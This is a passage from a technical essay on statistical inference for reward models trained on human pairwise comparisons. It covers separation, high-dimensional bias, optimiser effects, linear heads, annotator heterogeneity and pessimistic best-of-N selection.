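The loss has no finite minimiser if the response with a rare feature wins every comparison in which only one response has that feature. Suppose there are only ten such comparisons out of 10,000, and the response with the feature wins 75% of them in the population. The chance that it wins all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem for logistic regression. When some direction predicts every label correctly, the weights grow without limit, while their direction slowly approaches the one that separates the labels by the widest margin. In the ten-comparison example, starting from zero with γ = 0.1 and m = 32, the parameter reaches its target of 1.10 after about 100 passes, then continues to 3.4 after 1,000 and 5.7 after 10,000.

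The gradient noise shrinks as the parameter grows. Each of the ten comparisons has a gradient of size 1 − σ(θ), which is 0.25 at θ = 1.1 and 0.003 at θ = 5.7. At that point, a full pass moves the parameter by about 0.0001. A standard error based on the iterates would make this parameter look like one of the best determined in the model, although only ten comparisons bear on it.

The plug-in sandwich is also misleading here. Summed over the data, the curvature is 10σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) and the squared gradients are 10(1 − σ(θ))². The factor 1 − σ(θ) cancels in the sandwich, leaving a standard error of 1/(σ(θ)√10), or about 0.32. At θ = 5.7 the 95% interval runs from 5.1 to 6.4. The shortcut H⁻¹/n is usually less robust, but it does better here because its standard error is 5.6 and grows with θ, which makes the interval wide enough to include the target.

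Many ordinary features together can also cause separation. Sur and Candès (2018) state in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* that, for independent normal features unrelated to the labels, a large dataset is almost certainly separable once the number of features exceeds half the number of observations. With 4,096 features, this means fewer than 8,192 comparisons. If the features predict the labels, separation occurs with even fewer features per observation.

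Some combinations of parameters stay bounded even on separable data. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that, with a constant step size, the part of the weights perpendicular to the widest-margin direction converges, but to the minimiser of an exponential loss on the few observations nearest the margin. An interval for that limit would describe a different target from θ*. The error in the overall direction shrinks at a rate of 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of updates, t, for example from a thousand to a million.

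Dereich and Jentzen (2026), in *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer*, suggest that neural networks usually have this problem, with both gradient descent and Adam sending the parameters towards infinity. In earlier simulations that they discuss, averaging the whole path helped on strongly convex problems but seemed only to slow the estimate's progress in deep networks. Averages of the last 1,000 iterates often did better than unaveraged Adam. These averages can be good estimates, but that doesn't imply that they have the sandwich covariance.

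A single pass over human comparisons will probably stop well before this stage, and perfect separation is impossible if the data contain contradictory judgments of the same pair. The danger is greater when training makes repeated passes over a small dataset, or when features are rare.

### Parameters in proportion to the data

Classical theory keeps the number of parameters fixed while the sample size n grows. According to earlier work that Sur and Candès cite, the normal approximation still holds if n grows faster than the square of the number of parameters, which is about 17 million for 4,096 features. Textbooks often suggest that five or ten observations per parameter are enough.

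Sur and Candès tested this advice on logistic regressions with 4,000 observations and 800 independent normal features. The true log-odds had a variance of 5, so most outcomes were far from certain. For a coefficient whose true value was zero, the classical formula predicted a standard deviation of 2.66, but the standard deviation across 10,000 simulated datasets was about 4.75. Estimates of nonzero coefficients were also too large by about half on average.

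Their theory predicts both errors when the number of features is a fixed fraction of the sample size. The table shows its predictions for two fractions, with the variance of the log-odds set to 5 in both cases. The coverage figures are calculated from the standard deviations, assuming a normal interval with the classical width.

| Observations per parameter | Average inflation of coefficients | Actual standard deviation | Classical standard deviation | Coverage for a zero coefficient |
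|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 3.35 | 2.66 | 88% |
| 5 | 50% | 4.74 | 2.66 | 73% |

Coverage is worse for nonzero coefficients. With five observations per parameter, a coefficient of 10 is typically estimated at about 15, and the classical interval contains 10 only about half the time.

Likelihood-ratio tests, which compare the fit with and without a feature, also failed. When the true coefficient was zero, Sur and Candès found p-values below 5% in 10.77% of simulations and below 0.01% in 0.136%, nearly 14 times the correct rate. A developer who searches thousands of reward-model features for the most significant ones would therefore find many false positives.

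The earlier last-layer example, with about eight comparisons per parameter, falls between the two rows of the table. The table's numbers may not apply exactly, because language-model features are correlated and a short training run doesn't reach the exact minimiser.

In the setting that Sur and Candès study, the errors can be corrected. They depend on the true coefficients only through the variance of the log-odds, which Sur and Candès estimate by taking smaller and smaller subsamples until the data become separable. In simulations with ten observations per parameter and the variance known, the corrected test gave p-values below 5% in 5.01% of cases. Han and Xu (2024), in *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization*, correct the bias of gradient descent in high dimensions. Their method gives valid inference at each iteration, even before convergence. But it uses the full dataset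 at every step, and they demonstrate it on single-index and generalised logistic regression rather than language models.

### One pass leaves flat directions unsettled

The usual single pass over the data satisfies the theorem's requirement of fresh draws but involves few updates. For example, 33,000 prompts in batches of 64 give about 516.

Suvorikova, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *When Momentum Helps Polyak-Ruppert Averaging*, calculate how many updates are needed before the limiting distribution applies. They study quadratic losses with a constant step size and noise that doesn't depend on the parameters. With one observation per update and a fixed starting error, plain stochastic gradient descent needs many more than κ² updates before the starting error becomes negligible next to the standard error in the flattest direction, where κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest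 curvature to the smallest. Momentum reduces this to many more than κ updates.

A model with both the common and the rare feature has κ = 100. Suppose it starts at zero and is trained with the step size from the analysis, about 5.3, which is the reciprocal of the largest curvature. In the linear approximation, one pass over 10,000 comparisons in minibatches of 32 leaves the average for the rare feature 1.5 standard errors from its target. A 95% interval with the correct limiting standard error therefore covers the target only about 75% of the time. With minibatches of 128, the pass has fewer updates and the offset rises to 3.3 standard errors.

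Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient a little ahead of the current value, reduces the offset at m = 32 to about 0.3 standard errors and restores coverage to about 95%. Heavy-ball momentum, the other common form, also removes the starting error sooner, but it raises the variance in the steepest direction by a fraction of roughly κ^(3/2)/(8T), or 40% here. Neither form changes the limiting covariance.

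In an overparameterised network some curvatures are zero, so κ is infinite and no number of updates is enough. A pretrained starting point helps if it is already close to the target in the flat directions. But we can't check this from the path, because the average stays near the starting point in those directions either way.

### Adam and weight decay

Adam divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. A rare, large gradient raises the divisor as it enters the numerator, so it has less influence than it should. In the one-feature model, the larger gradients come from the 25% of comparisons in which the response with the feature loses. Adam therefore settles slightly above ln 3.

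*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves that this error can persist however long training continues. For a simple quadratic loss and data with two possible values, they show that Adam converges to the minimiser only if the data distribution is symmetric. For strongly convex losses, they bound the remaining error by a quantity proportional to 1/m and to 1 − β₂, where β₂ sets how slowly Adam forgets past squared gradients.

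For the one-feature models, a first-order calculation gives an upward shift of about

(1/(4mH)) × (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁β₂),

where β₁ plays the same role for the running average of gradients. The table uses m = 32 and the common setting β₁ = 0.9.

| β₂ | Shift, common feature | Shift, rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.00004 | 0.004 |
| 0.95 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| Standard error at n = 10,000 | 0.0231 | 0.231 |

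The shift is negligible for the common feature at both settings. For the rare feature at β₂ = 0.95, it is more than half a standard error. More comparisons would shrink the standard error but not the shift.

Recent central limit theorems for Adam centre on different points because they assume different schedules for its averaging parameters, β₁ and β₂. Dereich and Jentzen keep both fixed, as developers usually do. They prove that the averaged iterates are asymptotically normal around a point where Adam's average step is zero, which need not minimise the loss. Gao and Tan (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation*, instead give past gradients more weight in both running averages as the step size shrinks. Each gradient then has less and less influence on the divisor that scales it, and without weight decay the limit is a point where the ordinary gradient is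 zero.

*A Polyak-Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum* (2026) finds that Adam's averaged iterates have the same sandwich covariance, H⁻¹SH⁻¹, as those of SGD if the step sizes decay and the momentum schedule is suitable. Adam's scaling matrix P multiplies both the gradient noise and the expected gradient, so it cancels: (PH)⁻¹(PSP)(HP)⁻¹ = H⁻¹SH⁻¹. The result doesn't require P to converge.

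Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, moves the target directly. AdamW applies this shrinkage separately from the scaled gradient. Gao and Tan show that its limit satisfies

∇L(θ) = −λθ(√v + ε),

where λ is the strength of the decay, v the mean squared minibatch gradient, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 0.1 and m = 32, the common feature's parameter settles near 1.06 instead of 1.10, almost two standard errors too low. The rare feature's settles near 0.80. Because larger minibatches reduce v, the value that AdamW approaches also depends on the batch size.

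Weight decay may have little effect in a short run. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. At η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, this is a million steps, so a pass of 516 updates would shrink the starting weights by only about 0.05%.

An ordinary squared penalty on the weights can make H invertible by adding curvature in flat directions, but it adds no information from the data. The gradients have no noise in a direction that the data leave completely flat, so the sandwich estimator gives that direction a standard error of zero. In the product model, for instance, the penalty selects a = b, and the estimated standard error of the difference between a and b is zero, as if the data had determined it exactly.

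### Schedules, adapters and early stopping

The theorem assumes that steps shrink like a power of t, but language-model training often lowers them along a straight line to zero and keeps the last iterate. For one parameter with initial step size γ₀, the linear approximation gives the last iterate a variance of about

0.44 × (S/m) × √(γ₀/T)/H^(3/2).

The step size no longer cancels. For the common feature at γ₀ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.0239 after a pass over 10,000 comparisons, close to the sandwich value of 0.0231. After a pass over a million, it is 0.0076, more than three times the sandwich value of 0.0023. Averaging the whole run removes most of this excess once the parameter has settled. The schedule doesn't change the target, but the final iterates barely move, so their scatter is even less informative than under a constant step.

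LoRA changes the target because it restricts the model, and the best low-rank adjustment may fit the population less well than the best unrestricted one. Removing the r² redundant directions doesn't guarantee good curvature in the others. *Balanced LoRA* (2026) studies a one-layer linear problem in which LoRA approximates an ideal update Z. The difficulty of the optimisation depends on the gap between the r-th and (r + 1)-th singular values of Z, which measure the sizes of its successive rank-one parts. When the two values are nearly equal, the loss barely depends on which of the two parts the adapter keeps, so it has a nearly flat direction.

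Gao and Tan apply their theory to LoRA's rank-one components, each the product of a column of B and a row of A. They score each component by multiplying the squared lengths of these two vectors, estimate the score's variance with batch means, and remove components whose scores are significantly below a threshold. At matched ranks, this method performed as well as or better than existing ones on several language tasks.

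That success doesn't show that the component scores are identified. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, can be written as a sum of two components with scores of 1 and 1, or of two others with scores of 2 and 2. The loss depends only on the matrix, so it is the same for both splits. Gao and Tan assume that training converges to a single stable point. Weight decay may provide that stability, but the split then depends on the optimiser's settings as well as the data.

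Early stopping moves the target towards the starting point. Li and Giessing (2026), in *Statistical Inference on Gradient Flows*, separate its effects for full-dataset gradient descent with very small steps. Let θ̂(t) be the fitted value after training time t, and θ°(t) the value that the same training would reach on the whole population. Then

θ̂(t) − θ* = (θ̂(t) − θ°(t)) + (θ°(t) − θ*).

The first bracket is sampling error, and the second is a fixed bias from stopping early. They prove that the sampling error is approximately normal along the whole path at once, so the result holds even when the stopping time is chosen from the data. Their covariance estimate evolves alongside the parameters and needs no matrix inversion.

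After training for the equivalent of one pass at γ = 0.1, the rare feature has θ°(t) ≈ 0.08, with a standard error of 0.016. An interval from 0.05 to 0.11 is valid for the early-stopped target, but the target after full training is 1.10. Reducing the bias to a tenth of the final standard error would take about 60 passes.

The table summarises how each practice affects an otherwise well-behaved problem.

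| Practice | Target | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One pass from a pretrained start | Unchanged, but flat directions stay near the start | Unchanged in the limit |
| Momentum | Unchanged | Unchanged in the limit |
| Linear decay of the step to zero | Unchanged | Larger for the last iterate, unchanged for a long average |
| Adam with fixed β₂ | Moves when gradients are asymmetric | Depends on Adam's own dynamics |
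| Adam with lengthening memory | Unchanged | Unchanged in the limit |
| AdamW weight decay | Moves towards zero | Changes with the target |
| LoRA | Best fit within the low-rank family | Changes with the target; undefined for individual factors |
| Early stopping | Moves towards the start | Smaller in flat directions |

### Well-determined scores from undetermined parameters

Nobody uses a reward model for its individual weights, so it may not matter that they have no unique values. In the product model, the score gap ab has a standard error even though a and b individually do not. Applying H⁺SH⁺ to the gap gives a variance of 5.33/n at every point on the curve, or a standard error of 0.0231 at n = 10,000, the same as in the original one-parameter model. Working with the gap instead of the weights is the best reply to the problem of singular curvature, and it is correct whenever every minimiser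 gives the same value for that gap.

The standard error formula with H⁺ fails when new responses differ in ways that the training comparisons never varied. Suppose every training response with a worked example also has a heading, and the model has a separate parameter for each. The data determine only the sum of the two parameters, ln 3. Stochastic gradient descent always changes both by the same amount, so their difference stays at its initial value. If both start at zero, a worked example without a heading scores 0.55. If they start at 0.5 and −0.5, it scores 1.05. In both cases the formula gives a standard error of 0.012, half that of the sum, although the data don't determine this score at all.

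Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2022), in *Inference on Strongly Identified Functionals of Weakly Identified Functions*, give a general condition for inference about a quantity when the underlying function isn't unique. Their applications are in causal inference, but the condition has a simple counterpart for a last-layer reward model. For a score gap dᵀθ, consider the problem of minimising

½ξᵀHξ − dᵀξ

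over vectors ξ. If d lies entirely in directions that have curvature, a solution exists and satisfies Hξ = d. The standard error of the gap is then √(ξᵀSξ/n), with ξ taking the place of H⁻¹d. If d has any component in a flat direction, the expression has no minimum, because ξ can grow in that direction without any cost from the quadratic term.

In very large models, the gap may not have an ordinary standard error even if curvature is positive in every direction. Suppose the curvatures are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the gap's components in the same directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. When S = H, each direction adds its squared component divided by its curvature to the variance. That amount is 1 for every direction, so the total over infinitely many directions is infinite. Unlimited data would determine the gap, but the estimate's error wouldn't shrink like 1/√n. If the components fall like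 1/j³ instead, the total is about 1.08, and an ordinary standard error exists. Bennett and colleagues call a quantity strongly identified when it meets their condition, which rules out the infinite case.

They obtain valid intervals from specially constructed, debiased estimators, not from the path of one training run. For a reward model trained in the usual way, the parameters must also have had time to settle in the directions that affect the gap, and the minimum must be finite in those directions. The gap must be nearly linear in the parameters over the region where the iterates move. Otherwise, the developer should average the gap itself along the path. In the earlier example of two points on the curve, averaging the products gives exactly ln 3 (about 1.099), while multiplying the averaged parameters gives 1.236.

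A developer can check part of this by training from several starting points and comparing the reward gaps across runs. Differences larger than the expected minibatch noise suggest that a gap depends on the starting point, either because the data do not determine it or because training was too short. Agreement is weaker evidence, because runs from one pretrained network share nearly all their starting values and can therefore agree closely on a gap that the comparisons do not determine.

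## Which quantities can still get a valid interval?

Freezing every layer except the last removes most of these problems. The developer computes the features φ(x, y) of each response once and fits only the linear head θ, so the score is θᵀφ(x, y). Score gaps and win probabilities can then get ordinary confidence intervals, provided that the comparisons greatly outnumber the features and the feature differences between compared responses vary in every direction that affects the quantity being estimated.

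### The loss for a linear head

For one comparison, let Δφ be the first response's features minus the second's, and let p = σ(θᵀΔφ) be the model's probability that the first response wins. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ. Its curvature in any direction u is p(1 − p)(uᵀΔφ)², which is never negative, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is global. The minimum is unique if the feature differences span the feature space, and finite if no direction separates the labels.

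Let q be the actual probability that the first response wins. The gradient is −(1 − p)Δφ with probability q and pΔφ otherwise, which gives

H = E[p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ] and S = E[(q(1 − q) + (q − p)²)ΔφΔφᵀ],

both at θ*. In S, the term q(1 − q) is noise in people's choices and (q − p)² is the model's own error. If the model is right, the second term vanishes and S equals H.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that the fitted head is asymptotically normal when each prompt supplies a ranking of K responses. If the developer splits the rankings into pairs, the covariance is the cluster-robust sandwich, with each ranking as a cluster. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient than splitting it if the ranking model is correct. When the responses are equally good, it would reduce the standard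 error by about 3% for rankings of four and 6% for rankings of nine.

### Score gaps and win probabilities

The score gap between two responses with feature difference d is dᵀθ, and its standard error is SE(gap) = √(dᵀH⁻¹SH⁻¹d/n). The model's win probability, π = σ(dᵀθ), is a curved function of the gap. The delta method replaces the curve with its tangent, whose slope is π(1 − π), so

SE(π) ≈ π(1 − π) × SE(gap).

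Suppose a head has two features, one for a worked example and one for an opening summary. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons for each pairing of a worked example, a summary and a plain response. The worked example beats the plain response 75% of the time and the summary 66.7% of the time, and the summary beats the plain response 60% of the time. These rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a weight of ln 3 for the worked example and ln 1.5 for the summary. The table gives the resulting 95% intervals, with the ends of each gap interval converted to win probabilities.

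| Comparison | Score gap | Standard error | Interval for the gap | Interval for the win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example against plain | 1.099 | 0.0575 | 0.986 to 1.211 | 72.8% to 77.1% |
| Summary against plain | 0.405 | 0.0541 | 0.299 to 0.511 | 57.4% to 62.5% |
| Worked example against summary | 0.693 | 0.0553 | 0.585 to 0.801 | 64.2% to 69.0% |
| Both features against plain | 1.504 | 0.0970 | 1.314 to 1.694 | 78.8% to 84.5% |

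The 1,000 direct comparisons between a worked example and a summary would give a standard error of 0.067 on their own. The other 2,000 comparisons provide indirect evidence through the plain response and reduce it to 0.055. Nobody compared a response that had both features with a plain one, so the last row relies entirely on the assumption that the two effects are additive.

The standard error for the third row requires the covariance between the two weights. Their errors are positively correlated and partly cancel in the difference. Treating the errors as independent would give a standard error of 0.079, which is 43% too large.

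Converting the ends of the gap interval to win probabilities is safer than using SE(π) directly, which is the delta method. In the third row the two methods agree to within 0.1 percentage points. But for a gap of 4 with a standard error of 1, the delta method gives an interval of 95% to 102% for the win probability, whereas converting the ends gives 88% to 99.7%. The converted interval has exactly the same coverage as the interval for the gap.

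### What a ridge penalty does

A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss. It changes the curvature from H to H + λI, which always has an inverse, and it keeps the minimum finite even when the labels are separable. But it also moves the target to

θ_λ ≈ θ* − λ(H + λI)⁻¹θ*.

The penalty shifts the target most where the data contain the least information. With λ = 0.001 and 10,000 comparisons, the target for the common feature in the earlier one-feature example moves from ln 3 (1.099) to 1.093, a quarter of a standard error, while the target for the rare feature moves to 0.737. The penalty also lowers the rare feature's standard error from 0.231 to 0.138, so the interval is narrower, but it contains ln 3 only about 25% of the time.

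The shift stays small relative to the standard error only if λ shrinks faster than 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues suggest a value that shrinks like 1/n. At λ = 1/n = 0.0001, the rare feature's target moves by about 0.06, a quarter of its standard error.

A Bayesian linear head, one of the methods in the benchmark *RewardUQ* (2026), treats the penalty as a normal prior. In a completely flat direction, the penalised sandwich gives a standard error of zero, while the Bayesian head gives the prior's width. From that width, the developer can at least see that the data contain no information about the direction, although the number comes from the choice of λ.

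### What the interval leaves out

The interval treats the features as given. Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, study a similar problem in economics, where researchers use embeddings of text and images as controls when estimating causal effects. With a fixed embedding, the usual interval is valid for a target specific to that embedding. The target can differ from the causal effect if the embedding discards information that matters for both the outcome and the weights that balance the groups. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend reporting bounds on the difference unless the researcher can show that it is negligible. They judge its plausible size by deleting a known input, such as the images, and measuring the resulting errors.

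A linear head estimates the best score that is linear in the frozen features. If the network doesn't represent whether a claim is true, adding comparisons will narrow the interval but won't make the head reward truth. A developer could remove groups of features, or take them from a different layer, and see how far the important score gaps move. If the gaps move by much more than their standard errors, that would indicate that the choice of features matters more than sampling.

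If the Bradley-Terry form is wrong, converting an interval for a reward gap to the probability scale gives an interval for the best-fitting model's win probability, which may differ from the rate at which people choose the response.

On new prompts, the interval accounts for unfamiliar differences between responses but not for changes in people's preferences. If a new pair of responses differs in a way that the training pairs rarely did, dᵀH⁻¹SH⁻¹d is large and the interval is suitably wide. If the features resemble those in the training pairs but people's preferences are different, the interval is misleadingly narrow. This can happen when a head fitted to requests for explanations scores answers to casual questions.

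### Features learned from the same comparisons

Developers often fine-tune the network on the comparisons before fitting a head to the same comparisons. The features then depend on the labels, and the head's standard-error formula doesn't account for this. If the labels are unrelated to 20 independent candidate features and training keeps the one that fits best, the 95% interval for that feature's coefficient will exclude zero 64% of the time instead of 5%. Fine-tuning selects from a far larger set of possible features.

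Sample splitting solves this problem. The developer learns the features from one part of the data and fits the head to the rest. Given the first part, the features are fixed, so the ordinary interval is valid. *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (2018) points out that this redefines the target in terms of the learned features. A different split would give different features and therefore a different θ*. All of a prompt's comparisons, and ideally all of an annotator's, should go into the same part, because otherwise the two parts aren't independent.

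An even split leaves half the comparisons for fitting the head, which makes the standard errors 41% larger than using all of them would. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) reduces this loss of precision by averaging estimates over several splits, and proves a central limit theorem for properties such as a model's accuracy. A developer couldn't average the head weights, because weights from different splits multiply different features, but could average the score gap for a given pair of responses. The gaps from different splits would be estimated from much of the same data, so their average would need its own variance formula.

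Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also offer two methods that don't need a separate sample for choosing features. One tunes the embedding within each fold of the data, choosing from a fixed set of options, and the other tunes it with a joint loss. Both require the learned embedding to converge as the sample grows, which is hard to verify for a large fine-tuned network. Choosing features on a held-out sample avoids this requirement.

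The developer can also take features from a reward model that someone else trained on separate comparisons. *RewardUQ* found that linear heads did much better with such features than with those of a general-purpose language model. The developer should still check that the two datasets don't overlap.

### Annotators with different reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, extend the linear head to annotators who choose with different degrees of care or expertise. For an annotator with characteristics c, such as age and familiarity with language models, the probability that the first response wins is

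σ(s_γ(c) × θᵀΔφ), with s_γ(c) = ψ₀(c) + γᵀψ(c).

The scale s_γ(c) measures reliability. If the score gap is 1, an annotator with a scale of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a scale of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A negative scale means the annotator tends to pick the worse response. The term ψ₀ has a fixed coefficient because otherwise doubling every scale and halving every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged.

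The loss is convex in θ for a fixed γ and convex in γ for a fixed θ, but it need not be convex in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates. It takes a gradient step in θ over the whole dataset, then a gradient step in γ at the new θ, and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that the squared error after T rounds is at most

ρᵀb² + c₁ log(1/δ)/((1 − ρ)n)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n. In the first term, T is an exponent, ρ is below 1 and b measures the distance from the starting point to the truth. That term is the optimisation error, and the second is the sampling error.

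The proof requires these conditions:

- **Linear rewards and scales.** The features are known and bounded, and their number stays fixed as data accumulate.
- **Enough variation.** Both the feature differences and the annotators' characteristics vary in every direction, after weighting by the scale and the reward gap respectively.
- **Weak coupling.** A change in γ has only a limited effect on the gradient for θ, and vice versa.
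- **A good start.** Training begins within a fixed distance of the true parameters and uses small enough steps.

If T grows somewhat faster than log n, the optimisation error becomes negligible, and the estimates have the same limiting normal distribution as the exact maximum-likelihood fit. This result also requires the information matrix for θ, after accounting for γ, to have an inverse. That matrix is

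Ĩ = I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ,

where the I terms are blocks of the joint Fisher information. The subtraction accounts for having to estimate reliability, which widens the intervals. The covariance of θ is then Ĩ⁻¹/n. Liu and colleagues estimate Ĩ at the end of training, so their intervals come from a formula and not from the spread of the iterates. They also use the inverse information instead of the sandwich, and therefore assume that the model is correct.

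In simulations with three reward features and two reliability parameters, nominal 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true value in 94.8% to 95.8% of the 2,000 trials at each sample size. For the rewards of four test responses, coverage was 91.7% to 94.3% with 200 comparisons, about 92% with 400, and 94.9% to 95.3% with 600.

The application to language models is much harder. It uses PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 annotators from 75 countries, and 2,048 features from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Holding out a fifth of the 42,306 comparisons leaves about 17 per feature, compared with at least 67 in the simulations. Sur and Candès found inflated coefficients and intervals that were too narrow with 10 observations per feature, and *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends their theory to correlated features. Training used minibatches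 of 32, but the theorem covers gradients over the whole dataset. The step sizes also add up to only about 1.06. If these were plain gradient steps, the parameters would have stayed near their starting values in directions where the curvature is well below 1.

The comparisons aren't independent either, because each annotator made an average of 28. This matters most for the reliability coefficients, which describe annotators. The coefficient for ages 35 to 44 is 0.188, with an interval from 0.183 to 0.192, which implies a standard error of 0.0023. If individual reliability varies within age groups with a standard deviation of 0.1, that variation alone would produce a standard error of 0.0026, even if all 1,500 annotators were in this group. The interval is therefore probably much too narrow, and a cluster-robust covariance would be more suitable.

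The interval for the gap between two responses has a different problem. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two scores, reasoning that the responses are independent because they come from different language models. But both scores use the same estimate of θ, so their errors are correlated however the responses arose. The correct variance uses the feature difference d:

dᵀĨ⁻¹d/n.

In one of their examples, the scores are 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the gap runs from −1.138 to 1.183. If the errors in the two scores had equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the correct interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.39. They also give a wider bound for dependent responses, but using the feature difference makes that bound unnecessary.

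The extra width could affect their comparison of two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. They count a prompt as a tie if the interval for the gap includes zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, with ties counting as half, so it won only six more prompts than it lost. Intervals that are too wide would turn some real differences into ties and pull the win rate towards 50%.

### Choosing the highest lower bound

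Because best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring response, it favours responses whose rewards the model has overestimated. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with two options whose true mean rewards are 1 and 0. Nearly all the observations are of the better option. The worse one has a single observation, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, so it has the higher estimate about 16% of the time, however much data the better one has.

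Choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound greatly reduces this risk. With 10,000 observations in total and a multiplier of 1.96, this rule would pick the worse option only about 0.2% of the time. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the highest estimate loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, for any number of comparisons n above one. With the lower-bound rule, the loss shrinks like 1/√n.

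For a linear head, the pessimistic rule of Liu and colleagues chooses the response with the highest value of

θᵀφ − z√(φᵀĨ⁻¹φ/n),

where z is the multiplier. The rule changes the ranking only if some candidates' scores are less certain than others'. Liu and colleagues prove that its expected loss shrinks like 1/√n, and that the loss depends on how well the data cover the best responses, not all possible ones. But the proof requires z to be large enough for a region that contains all of θ*. With 2,048 features, a 95% region extends about 46 standard errors in any given direction, so the usual 1.96 is far too small for the guarantee.

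Shifting all the features by the same vector also changes the penalty, although it doesn't change the ranking of the estimates. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them provides information only about the second feature. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, the uncertainty of either score grows without limit, while the uncertainty of the gap between them stays bounded. They therefore subtract a reference vector from all the features, and suggest the most common feature vector in the data. For best-of-N sampling, the features of a baseline response to the same prompt would be a natural reference, since the bound would then apply to a score gap.

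Liu and colleagues tested the rule, without a reference vector, on 128 responses to each of 805 prompts. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the chosen responses. The table shows how much the lower bound raised the average score for plain best-of-N and for three versions that penalise either distance from a reference policy or short responses.

| N | Plain | Wasserstein penalty | KL penalty | Length penalty |
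|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.7 | −1.2 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| 40 | +5.1 | +5.4 | +0.3 | +3.3 |
| 60 | +5.7 | +12.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| 80 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +4.3 |
| 128 | +5.5 | +3.4 | −1.1 | +0.8 |

The lower bound did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but the gains are small. For the plain rule, they range from 0.7% to 2.2% of scores between 244 and 295. The comparisons share the same prompts and fitted head, so they aren't independent, and the results table has no standard errors. The judge is also a reward model, so it could share some of the head's mistakes.

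Scores still fell at large N under the pessimistic lower-bound rule, from 299.8 to 249.7. Plain best-of-N scores peaked at 294.7 with 40 candidates and fell to 244.3 with 128. With perfect knowledge of the rewards, more candidates could only help. For normally distributed features and a linear reward, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that the best achievable reward grows roughly like √(2 log N). The decline therefore suggests errors that the standard errors don't capture, such as missing information in the features.

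### Single-run inference for a head

A developer who wants standard errors from the path of a single training run should first fix the features using other data and list the score gaps of interest. If there are only a few comparisons per feature, it helps to use a smaller set of feature combinations chosen without looking at the labels, such as the leading principal components of the feature differences. The target is then the best score that is linear in those combinations.

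**Step size.** Rescaling the features so that the average of ΔφΔφᵀ is the identity matrix gives every direction a similar curvature, so one step size works for all of them. In the one-feature example, this multiplies the rare feature by ten. At γ = 0.1 and m = 32, the influence of earlier values on its parameter then fades as quickly as it does for the common feature, in about 53 updates instead of more than 5,000. Rescaling leaves the score gaps and their standard errors unchanged. The bias from a constant step is about 0.04 for the rare feature, or a sixth of its standard error. Repeating the run with half the step size would halve the bias, so a visible change in the average would mean that the original step was too large.

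**Number of updates.** With minibatches drawn with replacement, 20 passes over 10,000 comparisons take 6,250 updates and keep the algorithmic variance to 5% of the sampling variance. Dropping the first 500 updates removes nearly all the effect of the starting point. A run of this length contains about 59 effectively independent draws, so the estimated standard error is typically off by at least 9%. Reducing that error to 5% takes about 68 passes, which take little compute because the features are already in memory. The developer then multiplies the long-run variance of each score gap by m(1/n + 1/(mT)) to correct for repeated passes.

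When the data are clustered, the developer should build each minibatch from whole clusters and use the number of clusters in place of n in the correction. If prompts and annotators are crossed, the developer should compute the covariance after training instead.

To check the path's standard errors, the developer refits the head to 200 bootstrap samples of whole clusters. Even with 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, the 200 refits, at five Newton steps each, take about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. If the path gives a much smaller standard error than the bootstrap for gaps that depend on rare features, the run was probably too short.

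The bootstrap can also fail when there are too many features. A resample of 10,000 independent comparisons contains about 6,300 different ones, or 1.5 for each of 4,096 features. Even random labels become separable below two comparisons per feature, so most refits would have no finite minimum. With 500 features, the resample would have about 13 different comparisons per feature. The developer can then test the whole procedure by generating artificial labels from the fitted head, keeping the real feature differences, and counting how often the intervals contain the known score gaps.

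## What do experiments on language-model reward models show?

Nobody appears to have measured the coverage of single-run standard errors for a language-model reward model. *RewardUQ* surveys ensembles, Bayesian approximations and models that predict their own variance, but it lists no uncertainty method that uses the movement of the iterates.

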